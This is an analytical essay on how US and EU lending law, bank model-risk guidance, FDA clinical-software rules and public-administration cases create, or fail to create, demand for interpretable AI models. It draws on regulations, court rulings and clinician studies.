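When a lender uses a credit score in refusing someone, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to tell that person the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was one of them. These factors explain only the score, which may be only part of the decision, and the CFPB states that disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA duty. Scoring firms supply the key factors along with the score, so the FCRA gives them a reason to be able to rank their inputs, but not to prefer one type of model over another.

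### One refusal, from score to letter

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a $12,000 car loan. The bank's scorecard awards points for five factors, and she scores 152, below the pass mark of 200. The CFPB describes two ways for the bank to choose the reasons it gives her for the denial. It can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants.

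| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 50 | 30 | 56 | 36 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 36 | 21 | 43 | 28 |
| Record of late payments | 50 | 47 | none | 58 | 8 |
| Income | 45 | 41 | none | 47 | 2 |
| Length of residence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Total | 152 | 202 | | 232 | |

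Both methods rank debt and credit history as the top two reasons. If the bank gives a third reason, it will be length of residence under the first method and late payments under the second. The bureau accepts both methods. So even when a scorecard is fully transparent, the reasons given for a refusal depend partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

Using the first method, the bank might write:

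> We are unable to approve your application for a car loan of $12,000. The principal reasons are excessive obligations in relation to income, length of credit history, and length of residence.

The bank also includes a standard paragraph that describes the ban on discrimination and names the federal agency that enforces it against the bank. Because the scorecard drew on a credit report, the bank names the credit bureau that supplied the report, states that the bureau did not make the decision, and tells the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the bank used a bureau's score, it also discloses the score and the key factors behind it. The rules do not require anyone to tell her how much less debt would have got her the loan.

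If the bank replaces the scorecard with a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, debt may no longer have a fixed number of points, because it might count heavily against people with short credit histories and hardly at all against others. The bank then has to estimate each factor's contribution, usually with an attribution method such as SHAP. The CFPB allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two above, but both of those start from points for each factor, so it is unclear what the bank should compare its estimates with.

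A cautious compliance officer can avoid that argument by keeping the scorecard or buying a GAM, which gives interpretable models some protection. The protection is weak because the applicant gets the same kind of letter either way.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, and that not understanding their own methods is no defence. The bureau warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said lenders that use them must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

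That footnote is probably the closest a US agency has come to requiring interpretable models in consumer lending. Lenders could still use opaque models if they showed that their explanations were accurate. That condition was useful to firms selling interpretable models, because their competitors' customers had to do the extra work of meeting it.

A second circular, 2023-03, concerned the sample forms in an appendix to Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. Lenders who use the forms properly meet their duty, but the bureau told them to give the true reason even if it was not on the list, rather than choose the closest one. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of what he had been buying would probably have to be more precise than "purchasing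 history". The more unusual the data in a model, the more work lenders had to do to comply with this reading of the law.

The bureau withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It objected to guidance that adds to compliance burdens, said that it was cutting back enforcement, and set the documents aside for review. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group whose readers include lawyers who sue lenders, points out that the bureau did not criticise the reasoning of any particular document (NCLC, 2025).

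NCLC stresses that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation all remain in effect. Changing the regulation or the interpretation requires public notice and comment, but a new director could restore the circulars as quickly as they were withdrawn. The group has an interest in preserving the circulars' arguments, but it is right that the circulars never had the force of law and that a court may still find their reasoning persuasive.

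The withdrawal matters more for enforcement. The CFPB stated that it did not intend to prioritise enforcing withdrawn guidance, so a lender with an opaque model now runs less risk of being asked how it validated its explanations. Refused applicants can still sue for their actual losses and up to $10,000 each in punitive damages, but an applicant whose letter gives three plausible reasons has no cause to suspect that one of them is wrong.

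### What bank supervisors ask about models

Banks also answer to supervisors, whose main concern is that a bad model could lose the bank money. From 2011 supervisors used SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected people independent of a model's developers to check whether its design made sense, compare its forecasts with what happened, and keep monitoring it. They also expected banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operated.

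SR 11-7 did not rule out opaque models, but it created a group of experts inside each large bank whose job was to challenge models. These validators had weeks to examine a model and would ask harder questions than an applicant with only a refusal letter. They were potentially a better source of demand for interpretable AI than the duty to give reasons, because they wanted to understand the whole model and not just the main factors in one refusal.

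On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, whose cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state in the full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. In a footnote, they keep their power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

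Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, on the ground that they are new and changing fast, but other AI models remain covered. At a large bank, the guidance therefore covers a model that combines decision trees to score applicants, but not a language model that reads their bank statements and recommends whom to refuse. The agencies expect banks to apply their general risk management to excluded systems, so the language model, the more opaque of the two, has less specific guidance.

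The passage on conceptual soundness bears most directly on interpretable models. Validators are to assess and document a model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. The agencies write that it may be important to evaluate the theory behind some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Interpretability is therefore one option among several. A bank can instead benchmark its opaque model by comparing its results with those of an established one. Its validators will then learn how well the model performs but very little about how it works.

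Other parts of the text slightly favor simpler models. The agencies write that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity. They also expect a bank that buys a model to develop an understanding of its design, even when the vendor keeps the code or method secret, and a vendor with a readable model will find it easier to help the bank do this. But the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so the guidance gives validators little reason to object to a model that turns away good customers for strange reasons if the bank still makes money.

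The OCC issued its own notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. In the notice, the OCC said the agencies planned "in the near future" to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so.

The OCC (2026) has published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. It is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it lists credit decisions among the uses. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of nine factors a bank could weigh when judging how risky a use is. The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain,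 but says a bank's legal duties are the same whatever technology it uses.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new duties and that banks need not assess themselves against it. The OCC suggests ranking risks by their possible consequences and by how much freedom a system has, more than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money could therefore rank above a complex model that only drafts memos. This is a sensible way to use examiners' time, but it means opacity alone attracts little scrutiny.

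PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners have begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, now have questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). These questions may lead banks to keep better records of their models, but whether banks also buy different models depends on which answers examiners accept.

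### What European applicants can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts a firm's use of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A firm may make such decisions when a contract requires it, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases the person can contest the decision and insist that a human review it. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

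The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 settled who must explain a credit score when one firm calculates it and another acts on it. The Court of Justice was concerned that, if only the lender had made a decision, the scoring firm could refuse to explain its score and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The court therefore treated the score itself as the decision when the lender relies on it heavily, which places the duty on the firm that builds the model. This helps interpretable AI because it creates demand among firms that can act on it.

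Even after the ruling, Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer seriously considers each case and the score is only one of several inputs. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, partly closes this gap. It covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review. The directive does not prescribe the type of model.

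The Dun & Bradstreet ruling of 2025 came closest to defining a sufficient explanation. The firm must explain its procedure and principles concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is sufficient. The court added that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result.

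If the car buyer had applied in Vienna, the scoring firm might have told her that she would have passed with $9,000 less debt. An engineer can establish that without looking inside the model, by lowering the debt figure and running the model again. The statement is exactly true of the model, which no one can guarantee for an attribution score. So lenders can produce the form of explanation the court has suggested as easily from an opaque model as from a scorecard. A firm that published every coefficient of a transparent model might still fail the test because its customers could not follow them.

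Such explanations have their own weakness, which is that the lender chooses what to mention. Many changes might have reversed the refusal, such as less debt, a longer credit history, or a little of both, and the lender could pick the one least likely to embarrass it.

However, European law does more than American law to encourage honest explanations. A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's. An expert may therefore be able to compare the explanation with the model. A firm that expects this has a reason to give truthful explanations, which is easier when the model is interpretable by design.

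### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Firms that supply high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and technical documentation, and meet accuracy and security standards.

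Article 13 of the Act requires a supplier to design the system to be transparent enough for its user, here the lender, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. These duties come closer than any other rule in this area to regulating the model itself, because they apply to the design and exist before anyone has been refused a loan. But the mention of tools suggests that an opaque model with a good explanation program attached could comply. Much of this will depend on technical standards, which could favour interpretable models considerably if they require evidence that an explanation matches the model, but not if they require only clear instructions and a dashboard.

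Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a lender or other user of a high-risk system uses its output to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so in lending it will matter most where the GDPR gives no such right. The phrase "main elements" sounds more like the list of reasons US lenders must give than an account of how a model works.

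Lenders expected the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Difficulty with the technical standards was one cause of the delay. The right to an explanation applies to systems on the high-risk list, so for credit scoring it presumably also starts on 2 December 2027.

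A scoring system that reaches the market before December 2027 is subject to the new duties only if its supplier substantially modifies it afterwards. A firm with an opaque model almost ready to sell therefore has a good reason to release it before then. Systems could lose this exemption over time, because lenders refit their models as the economy and their customers change, but a routine refit may not count as a substantial modification.

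### How strong and how lasting the shelter is

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for looser rules. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she argues that supervisors had gradually extended the old model guidance beyond its purpose, and that fast-changing technology may need a different approach. She also worries about small banks, which have fewer people to deal with supervisors' demands. In a later speech, *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026), she adds that AI could widen access to credit, because a model that uses more kinds of data might identify people who have a poor credit history or none but enough monthly income to repay a loan. She warns that prescriptive rules could prevent this, but concedes that credit decisions raise more substantial legal challenges than other uses of AI.

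This argument deserves weight because most applicants would rather have a loan than an excellent explanation of why they were refused. If opaque models approve reliable borrowers whom scorecards turn away, a rule that favoured scorecards would harm those borrowers. Whether opaque models do so is a factual question about accuracy. But the argument is not a reason to avoid checking whether lenders' stated reasons are true, because a lender can pass such a check with any model it can explain.

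*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. US law already gives refused applicants a right to reasons, so the audits would be the larger change. They would not require interpretable models, but they would make it riskier for lenders to rely on untested explanations.

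The duty to give reasons is the stable part of this protection. In the United States it comes from a statute that has outlasted several generations of scoring technology and that no agency can repeal. The regulation also requires the reasons to be accurate, but the guidance on what this means for complex models was much easier to remove. The CFPB withdrew its circulars in a day, and the banking agencies replaced fifteen years of model guidance without any new law. They could reverse course as easily. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because of the growing risks from AI. In Europe the rights are written into legislation and backed by the Court of Justice, but the rules on model design have already been delayed by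 sixteen months.

This makes it hard for a firm to decide whether to spend ten years improving interpretable credit models. Lenders will still need reasons, but they can get them from attribution software or by rerunning an opaque model with different inputs. The firm's product has a clear advantage only when someone checks the reasons against the model. Whether that happens depends on examiners, courts and technical standards, and the firm cannot predict what they will require even two years ahead.

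## Medicine and public administration: demand for reasons and what buyers accept instead

American medical law rewards interpretability more directly than lending law does, because a firm can sell some software without regulatory review if doctors can independently check its advice. Government agencies had to justify their decisions long before they had computers, and courts have acted against agencies whose systems outsiders could not examine. Hospitals and agencies could therefore be good customers for interpretable AI, but most have accepted alternatives.

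### An exemption for advice that doctors can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software meant to diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that advises clinicians, known as clinical decision support, if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as test results and published guidelines, and offer recommendations to a health professional. Its maker must also intend that professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

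The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. The current text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and makes one minor correction. The agency recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by listing the software's inputs and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and on which patients. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. The agency adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

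In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a woman's medical record after her annual mammogram, including the radiologist's findings but not the image, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device because the doctor cannot tell which facts it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

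A GAM supplies the last of these automatically. The maker of an opaque model would have to add an attribution method, and the FDA does not specify how accurate that method must be. An exemption spares either maker the cost and delay of an FDA submission and the continuing duties of a device manufacturer. Interpretability therefore has commercial value even if no doctor looks at the reasons.

The 2026 revision made the exemption more useful to firms that sell interpretable models. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease was a device, however clearly it explained the score. The FDA has deleted that statement (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). It now says it will not enforce the device rules against certain tools that give a score or a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool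 meets the other criteria. One example is a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would need FDA review if it predicted an event within 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance.

GAMs and points systems produce scores like this. But the agency has only chosen not to enforce the law. It has not changed its interpretation, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that it could withdraw this leniency.

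The agency also seems to want less detail than before. A maker can summarise its general approach at a level suited to the user, and the FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" as one such approach. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome this. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how AI products could meet the criteria, which leaves their makers uncertain. A neural network might qualify if its maker described its data and testing well and listed the main variables behind each recommendation. If so, good documentation would help a product qualify at least as much as a readable model would.

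Nobody knows how many products rely on the exemption. A firm can decide for itself that its software qualifies, and it does not have to notify the FDA, so no official list exists.

Urgent advice never qualifies, because the doctor has too little time to review the program's reasoning. A program that searches records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, however simple its formula. The FDA also worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's commentary, objects that the agency supports this concern with only one source, an aeronautics paper from 2004. Better evidence now suggests that the FDA is right to worry.

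### What the authorised devices show doctors

The exemption excludes software that analyses images, so most medical AI doesn't qualify. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, covering about 1,195 different devices. Radiology accounted for 76 per cent of them. The agency granted 18 authorisations in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

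About 96 per cent went through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A readable model gives the maker no particular advantage in this comparison. When the FDA authorises a new type of device, later applicants can cite it as a precedent. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 authorisations for new types opened categories in which the agency later cleared 181 more devices. If the first device in a category is an opaque network, later devices only have to match it. About a quarter of the authorisations are for scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in, and hospitals that buy these machines may hardly notice that they include a model.

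*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed what 104 deep learning products show the doctor. The FDA had cleared these products for interpreting medical images between January 2016 and October 2023. Most often, the products gave no explanation. Most of the others marked the location of a finding, for example with a box or a heat map. Five products described the finding in words such as "round", five gave measurements, and one retrieved similar cases from its training data. None showed how the image would have to change for the model to reach a different answer.

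The FDA's categories account for much of this. Of the 104 products, 59 per cent were triage tools, which move suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. These tools do not mark where the problem is, and the main study their makers need is a test of the software alone. Software that marks and grades lesions falls into a different category, where the maker usually also has to test how doctors perform with it. Because of this extra testing, it may be cheaper for a firm to sell imaging software that explains less.

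The FDA instead asks for evidence of performance, but the public part of that evidence is often limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that the published material on 691 devices left out the study design for 323 of them. Only six reported data from randomised trials. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 came with complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test classifies correctly) and specificity (the same share for healthy patients).

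*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered trials. Only three trials had a main measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search relied largely on links in the FDA's summaries. It could miss a trial that began elsewhere after clearance, such as Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, which enrolled more than 100,000 women. Even so, hospitals that accept validation in place of explanation often have little of it to examine.

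The FDA appears likely to take the same approach to generative AI. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the agency has proposed testing the competence of such products on benchmarks and then confirming it in clinical use. This resembles how a medical board examines a doctor.

European law requires somewhat more. As with credit scoring, the AI Act requires that users be able to interpret the output, though for medical devices this duty begins only in August 2028. The separate right to an explanation of a decision generally does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* overstates the law when it describes the Act as requiring any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

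### Should doctors ask for reasons or for results?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that regulators and doctors are right to put performance first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that careful testing matters more than a plausible account of the mechanism. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler, more patients may die.

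Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) add that the available explanations are not good enough to rely on. A heat map of a chest X-ray shows which region influenced the model, but not what the model found there. A doctor who sees part of the lung highlighted may assume the model has detected an infection, when it may be responding to the outline of the heart or a fault in the image. They think current methods cannot support decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases instead, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) also warns that a rule requiring explanations would, for opaque models, require post-hoc ones.

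Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shares this distrust of post-hoc explanation but draws the opposite conclusion, that developers should build interpretable models from the start because opaque ones hide mistakes. If an explanation matched an opaque model for every patient, she argued in 2019, nobody would need the original model. If it does not match, it is wrong about some patients, and the doctor cannot tell which. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) makes a similar argument about models that predict cancer survival.

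Well-known examples of hidden mistakes include a model that rated pneumonia patients as safer if they had asthma. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recount another, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia relied on features of the X-rays that were specific to each hospital. John Zech and colleagues, who reported this in 2018, noticed that the network did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. Heat maps then helped them find out which parts of the images it was using. Both sides can cite this case, because validation revealed the problem, though only because somebody tested the network on X-rays from other hospitals, and an explanation helped specialists diagnose it.

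The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since neither trusts post-hoc explanations at the bedside. They disagree mainly over whether testing finds most errors and whether interpretable models are less accurate. The philosopher Hatherley objects to London's view for a different reason, arguing that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore good advice that they do not understand, or follow bad advice because the model is usually right. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes a related argument, that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and a model more accurate together.

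Doctors' wishes have received little attention. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, observed that machine learning researchers often justified their work by saying that doctors would refuse advice without reasons, yet few had asked doctors what they wanted to know. Suppliers have since released hundreds of products that offer no reasons. The FDA's list does not show how many of these products hospitals use, but so many firms would probably not have released them if doctors generally refused them.

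### An experiment with a biased model

In a 2023 study published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants went online to review descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see the predictions with heat maps.

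Every clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably good model and some from a deliberately biased one. One biased model overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps could show clinicians that such a model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

| What the clinician saw | Share of diagnoses correct | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
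| Good model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Good model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the good model helped it, and the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. That recovery could easily be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The results are strong evidence of automation bias among clinicians, even though they faced none of the time pressure that concerns the FDA.

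The experiment was limited because it used on-screen cases instead of live patients, few participants read X-rays for a living, and heat maps are among the weakest kinds of explanation. Specialists given a stronger kind might do better.

Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the suspicious region marked on the patient's own X-ray, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked region made more correct diagnoses than those who saw earlier cases. But physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a marked region, whether or not the advice was right. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the general danger that a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust wrong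 advice.

Both trials tested explanations attached to AI that reads images, so Rudin could reply that neither tested a model that is interpretable by design. In the best-known experiment on such models, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed members of the public a simple linear model's predictions of apartment prices, with the model's workings either visible or hidden. People who could see the workings were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Doctors know more about patients than most people know about property, so the result may not carry over to medicine. Still, there is little experimental evidence that doctors will catch a model's errors simply because they can read the model.

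Interpretability is probably worth more to the people who build, test and audit medical models than to the doctors who use them, because engineers can spend weeks on a model while a doctor has a few minutes. But hospitals buy products for doctors, so a firm that sells inspection tools to other developers has far fewer customers.

### Government's duty to give reasons

Public agencies owe reasons because they have power over people who cannot choose a different provider. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that before a state stops welfare recipients' payments, it must tell them why and let them contest the reasons at a hearing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and many national laws impose a similar duty on national authorities.

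France comes closest to requiring the model itself to be interpretable. Its Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency may not base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The agency must be able to explain to that person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed their case. Agencies can avoid this rule by having an official make the final decision, with a self-learning model as an aid.

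The reasons for most administrative decisions are a legal provision and the facts that fall under it. A program that calculates a pension from age and contributions can supply these reasons without any special technology. Machine learning is more useful for predictions, such as which benefit claims an inspector should look at first. An agency often does not have to explain that choice, because opening an inquiry does not yet decide anything. The duty to give reasons is therefore stronger for decisions that simple rules already handle than for predictions, where an interpretable model would add most.

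### Two systems that courts would not accept

The Houston school district scored its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimates a teacher's effect by comparing her pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissing teachers. SAS treated the details as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce the scores. A known error was hard to correct because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

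In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their claim to trial, reasoning that people who may lose their jobs over a score need a fair chance to check it. The district settled that October, before any trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, known as SyRI, linked records on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. Authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because fraudsters might adapt. It told the court that SyRI merely compared records using a simple decision tree, but the judges said they could not check this. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human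 Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The government did not appeal.

Both systems were opaque because their owners kept them secret, not because they used machine learning. EVAAS is a family of regression models, and SyRI, if the government described it truthfully, was even simpler. A GAM would have run into the same trouble if its owner had hidden the curves. A government can fix this by requiring disclosure and access for independent experts in the contract, without buying a different kind of model.

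Courts do not always require even that. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its owner would not reveal how it weighted its inputs. The court let judges keep consulting it in sentencing, provided the reports they read carried written warnings about its limits.

### Canada's directive and the public registers

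Canada has made explanation a condition of using automated systems in federal government. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a federal department that wants software to make or assist decisions about people must first complete a long questionnaire, and the resulting score assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Departments must keep the right to inspect and test commercial software. For higher-impact systems, they must also give anyone they refuse a plain-language explanation that includes the criteria and main factors in the decision.

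The questionnaire adds a few points if the algorithm is a trade secret or is hard to interpret, but a department can offset them. A project that scores 54 per cent, for example, is on level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department can show enough consultation, testing and privacy protection to earn 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the rules take 15 per cent off the project's score. It then drops to level II, where the system may decide alone. Good safeguards may well justify this, but the department has met the standard by adding procedures around a model that is as hard to interpret as before.

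Algorithm registers are public lists of the systems an administration uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first in 2020, the Dutch national register followed in 2022, and Canada's federal government published one with more than 400 AI systems in late 2025. In principle, a register could help suppliers of interpretable models by showing journalists and rival suppliers which agencies use worse systems.

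Audits suggest that the registers have mostly been too incomplete for this. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations in 2024 and found 433 AI systems, only about 5 per cent of which appeared in the national register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. In Britain, central departments had to start publishing such records in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 by January 2025. Entries also tend to describe a system's purpose and data more fully than its method, which makes it hard to tell a points system from a neural network.

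Direct surveys give more detail about the models. In 2020 David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford and New York University examined 142 US federal agencies and found 157 uses of machine learning or related methods. They judged only 12 per cent of these uses to be technically sophisticated. Agencies' own staff had built just over half of the 157. The Dutch auditors reported in 2021 that the algorithms that made decisions without human involvement did only simple administrative work. Agencies have since adopted many language models, but these surveys suggest that government made little use of complex models in the years when it was writing its transparency rules.

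### What agencies buy

Agencies have chosen interpretable models, simple rules, opaque models and paperwork, and the Netherlands alone has examples of most of these. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients for investigation with a model that combined 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person. The consultancy Accenture helped develop it. The city stopped using the model after its own auditors criticised it for, among other things, the risk of biased results.

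Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, which it built for a similar purpose. The system used an explainable boosting machine, a modern kind of GAM, with 15 facts about each applicant, and officials could see how each fact affected the score. The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, found that an early version flagged too many migrants, and adjusted it. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped it after spending about €500,000, according to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

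Smart Check is the clearest example of an agency choosing an interpretable model, as the hopeful claim requires. The project failed anyway, and the city discovered the bias by counting whom the model flagged, a method that works for any kind of model. The failure does not show that GAMs are bad models, since an opaque one might have done no better with the same data.

Simple rules have been adopted more widely, though hardly any of the many agencies that use them pay for them. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts consult before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, adds up points for nine factors such as age and past convictions. The foundation behind it publishes the weights and charges nothing. Anyone can check a score by hand, so the tool almost fully meets the demand for reasons, but it leaves suppliers of interpretable AI little to sell.

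### Hospitals and agencies as customers

The two sectors differ most in how often suppliers can sell the same thing.

| | Medicine | Public administration |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Hospitals and clinics, partly through what insurers pay them | Taxpayers, through agency budgets, often for the agency's own staff |
| How often | Repeatedly, for one product at many sites | One project at a time, for one programme or city |
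| Mainly for what | Performance, speed and regulatory clearance | Working software, impact assessments and records |
| Reward for interpretability | Exemption from device rules, if the software avoids images and urgent decisions | Less risk in court, a slightly better impact score |
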